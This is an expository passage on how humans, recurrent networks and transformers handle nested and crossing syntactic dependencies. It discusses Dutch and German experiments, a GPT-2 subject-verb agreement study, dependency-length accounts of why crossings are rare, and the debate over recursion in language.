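The participants spoke Dutch, which may have given them practice with crossing dependencies. De Vries and colleagues (2012), in *Processing multiple non-adjacent dependencies*, tested speakers of both German and Dutch and found that their native language made little difference. Both groups had trouble with the middle of three nested links, but not with the middle of three crossing ones.

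English readers have similar trouble with the middle verb. The sentence "The cat that the dogs that the lady owns know runs" is ungrammatical without "know". Yet readers do not find complete sentences of this kind more acceptable than ones that lack the middle verb, as *The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language* describes. One explanation is that people forget one of the three verbs they were expecting.

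German readers show the opposite effect. Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016) discuss the proposal that German speakers remember the missing verb better because their subordinate clauses usually end in verbs, which gives them more practice at waiting for one. A fixed memory limit would not explain the difference between the languages.

In real sentences, too, the middle dependency may be the hardest even when the dependencies cross. In the 1986 study, Dutch listeners scored 1.17 on questions about the first noun of a three-verb sentence, 0.83 on the second and 1.50 on the third. The middle noun was also the hardest for both German groups.

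### Recurrent networks also favoured crossing

Small recurrent networks produced a similar ranking long before transformers. Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, trained them on simple artificial languages. The networks matched people in the relative difficulty of nesting and crossing, and in how both compare with right-branching sentences such as "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog", which people find easy.

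*The language faculty that wasn't* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015) describes a later simulation by Christiansen and MacDonald that used more English-like sentences. Two grammars shared most of their rules, but one had nested relative clauses and the other had crossing noun-verb links. After training, the networks predicted each next word in ten new sentences of each kind. Nesting and crossing were equally difficult with one level of embedding, but with two levels the networks made smaller errors on crossing, as people had in the Dutch and German study.

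The grammars used in the simulation may have given crossing sentences an advantage. The nested grammar used a general rule that could place one relative clause inside another. The crossing grammar listed four complete sentence patterns, with at most three verbs, so a network could learn each pattern separately. Only the nested sentences contained the word "who". The simulation shows that a network without a built-in stack can reproduce the human ranking, but not that the crossing links themselves caused that ranking.

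### Transformers on nested agreement

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers could match each of two verbs to its subject. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the outer link joins "keys" to "are", and the inner link joins "man" to "holds". They compared the probabilities a model gave to the singular and plural forms of each verb, so guessing would be right half the time. A longer version, "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", put three words between "man" and "holds".

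Four sizes of GPT-2 did very well on the inner verb of the short sentences. The largest was also close to perfect on the outer verb, while the smaller ones got it wrong up to 20% of the time when the two subjects differed in number. The GPT-2 models did much better than an LSTM, which got the outer verb wrong more than 20% of the time in every condition.

In the longer sentences, all four GPT-2 models fell below chance on the inner verb when a singular subject stood between two plural nouns. For example, in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", the models tended to prefer "hold". They stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it was farther from its subject, so distance alone cannot explain the errors.

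The short sentences may have been too easy a test of nesting, because the inner verb comes right after its subject and a model can get it right by copying the number of the nearest noun. In the longer example, that shortcut gives the wrong answer. So does choosing the number that most of the nouns have, because two of the three are plural. To choose "holds", the model has to identify the subject of the inner clause.

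The GPT-2 models also generally preferred plural verbs, which may be why they did not fall below chance in the reverse case, where a plural subject stood between two singular nouns. RoBERTa, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, fell below chance in both cases. Lakretz and colleagues also tested two Italian transformers, but these failed on the outer verb even in the short sentences, probably because they had too little training.

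People also find the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance in earlier experiments by Lakretz and others. The failures of GPT-2 and RoBERTa reported in 2022 therefore show a real difference between people and those models. Both models date from 2019, so their errors don't show that current models would fail. The test sentences are public, so newer models can be tested on them, but the sentences may also have been in those models' training data.

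The same method would not work for Dutch verb clusters, because the verbs after the auxiliary in these sentences are all infinitives, which do not change with the number of their subjects. A Dutch test would need questions about who did what, as in the human experiments. In Swiss German, researchers could instead test a model on pairs of sentences with the right and wrong case on a noun.

### Why crossing links are rare

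Most languages have some crossing links, but they are rare within each language, perhaps partly because speakers prefer to keep linked words close together. A link between neighbouring words cannot cross another link, because there is no word between them for the other link to reach. Yadav and colleagues attribute this idea to 2006 work by Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho.

Four words joined in two pairs show how much this could explain. There are three possible arrangements, and if the order were random, each would occur a third of the time:

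| arrangement | distances | total |
|---|---|---|
| side by side | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| nested | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| crossing | 2 and 2 | 4 |

A preference for a short total link length makes crossing less common than it would be by chance. But it makes nesting less common by the same amount, so in this simple case it cannot explain why language has more nesting than crossing. The comparison is more complicated in real sentences because links share words. Yadav and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of real sentences, the preference for short links did not fully explain why crossings are rare.

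Sometimes a crossing shortens the links. In "Yesterday a letter came from my sister", the link between "letter" and "from" crosses the link between "yesterday" and "came". Moving "from my sister" next to "letter" removes the crossing but lengthens two other links:

| sentence | yesterday–came | letter–came | letter–from | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday a letter came from my sister | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
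| Yesterday a letter from my sister came | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

This fits a finding, cited by Yadav and colleagues, that English speakers are more willing to move a relative clause to the end of a sentence when the clause is long.

Crossing and distance are hard to separate in real sentences, as they were in the early bracket corpora. An experimenter can give nested and crossing brackets the same distribution of distances, but rearranging Dutch or German sentences to match their distances would produce sentences that nobody says.

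Counts of crossings also depend on the texts and on which links annotators mark. Much of the data comes from news, and conversation may contain more crossings. Most annotation covers only grammatical links, not links of meaning. In "The police want to arrest Karras in Singapore", an example from Torstensson and Holmström, the grammatical tree links "police" to "want" but not to "arrest", although the police would do the arresting. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had both kinds of link in mind, so the rarity of grammatical crossings is only weak evidence against their crossing language as a model of text.

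### Does the success of crossing count against recursion?

In 2002, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion might be the only uniquely human part of the language faculty. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that context-sensitivity is a more useful bias than recursion, which seems to count against this view.

Christiansen and Chater object to the 2002 proposal on other grounds. They argue that people learn to handle nested sentences through general sequence-learning skills, without a special mechanism for recursion. They point out that doubly nested clauses are almost absent from speech, that people struggle to understand them, and that the difficulty varies with language and education. The usual reply is that grammar allows unlimited nesting but memory limits how much people can use. Christiansen and Chater answer that memory limits shared by all humans cannot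 explain why speakers of different languages struggle with different structures.

The results with brackets have less bearing on this dispute, because recursion does not require nested links between words. The Dutch and German sentences about the binoculars both say that the binoculars helped Timo see the athlete run, which places one event inside another. The meaning is equally recursive in both languages, although the links cross in Dutch and nest in German. A grammar for crossing links can also be recursive. The grammar for the copy language, for example, builds longer strings by applying a rule to its own output. Someone who believes that recursion is the core of language can therefore accept that crossing brackets are better practice.

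Brackets also leave out much of what makes a sentence recursive. Each bracket has exactly one partner, and neither is subordinate to the other. A verb such as "arrest" can have several dependents, including the person arrested and the place, and can itself depend on another verb. Linguists call a word that has dependents a head, and heads allow a whole phrase to act as part of a larger one. Brackets also have no meanings, whereas a listener can often use meaning to work out who did what even when the word order is difficult.

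Papadimitriou and Jurafsky present their results as a source of hypotheses about human learning, not as proof. That caution is justified because a transformer's memory is very different from a person's. Attention gives the transformer direct access to every earlier token in its input, much like the random-access memory that Uddén and colleagues contrast with a stack. Practice on crossing brackets might help a transformer use that access better, but a child cannot look back over an exact record of hundreds of words and might not benefit from the same bias.
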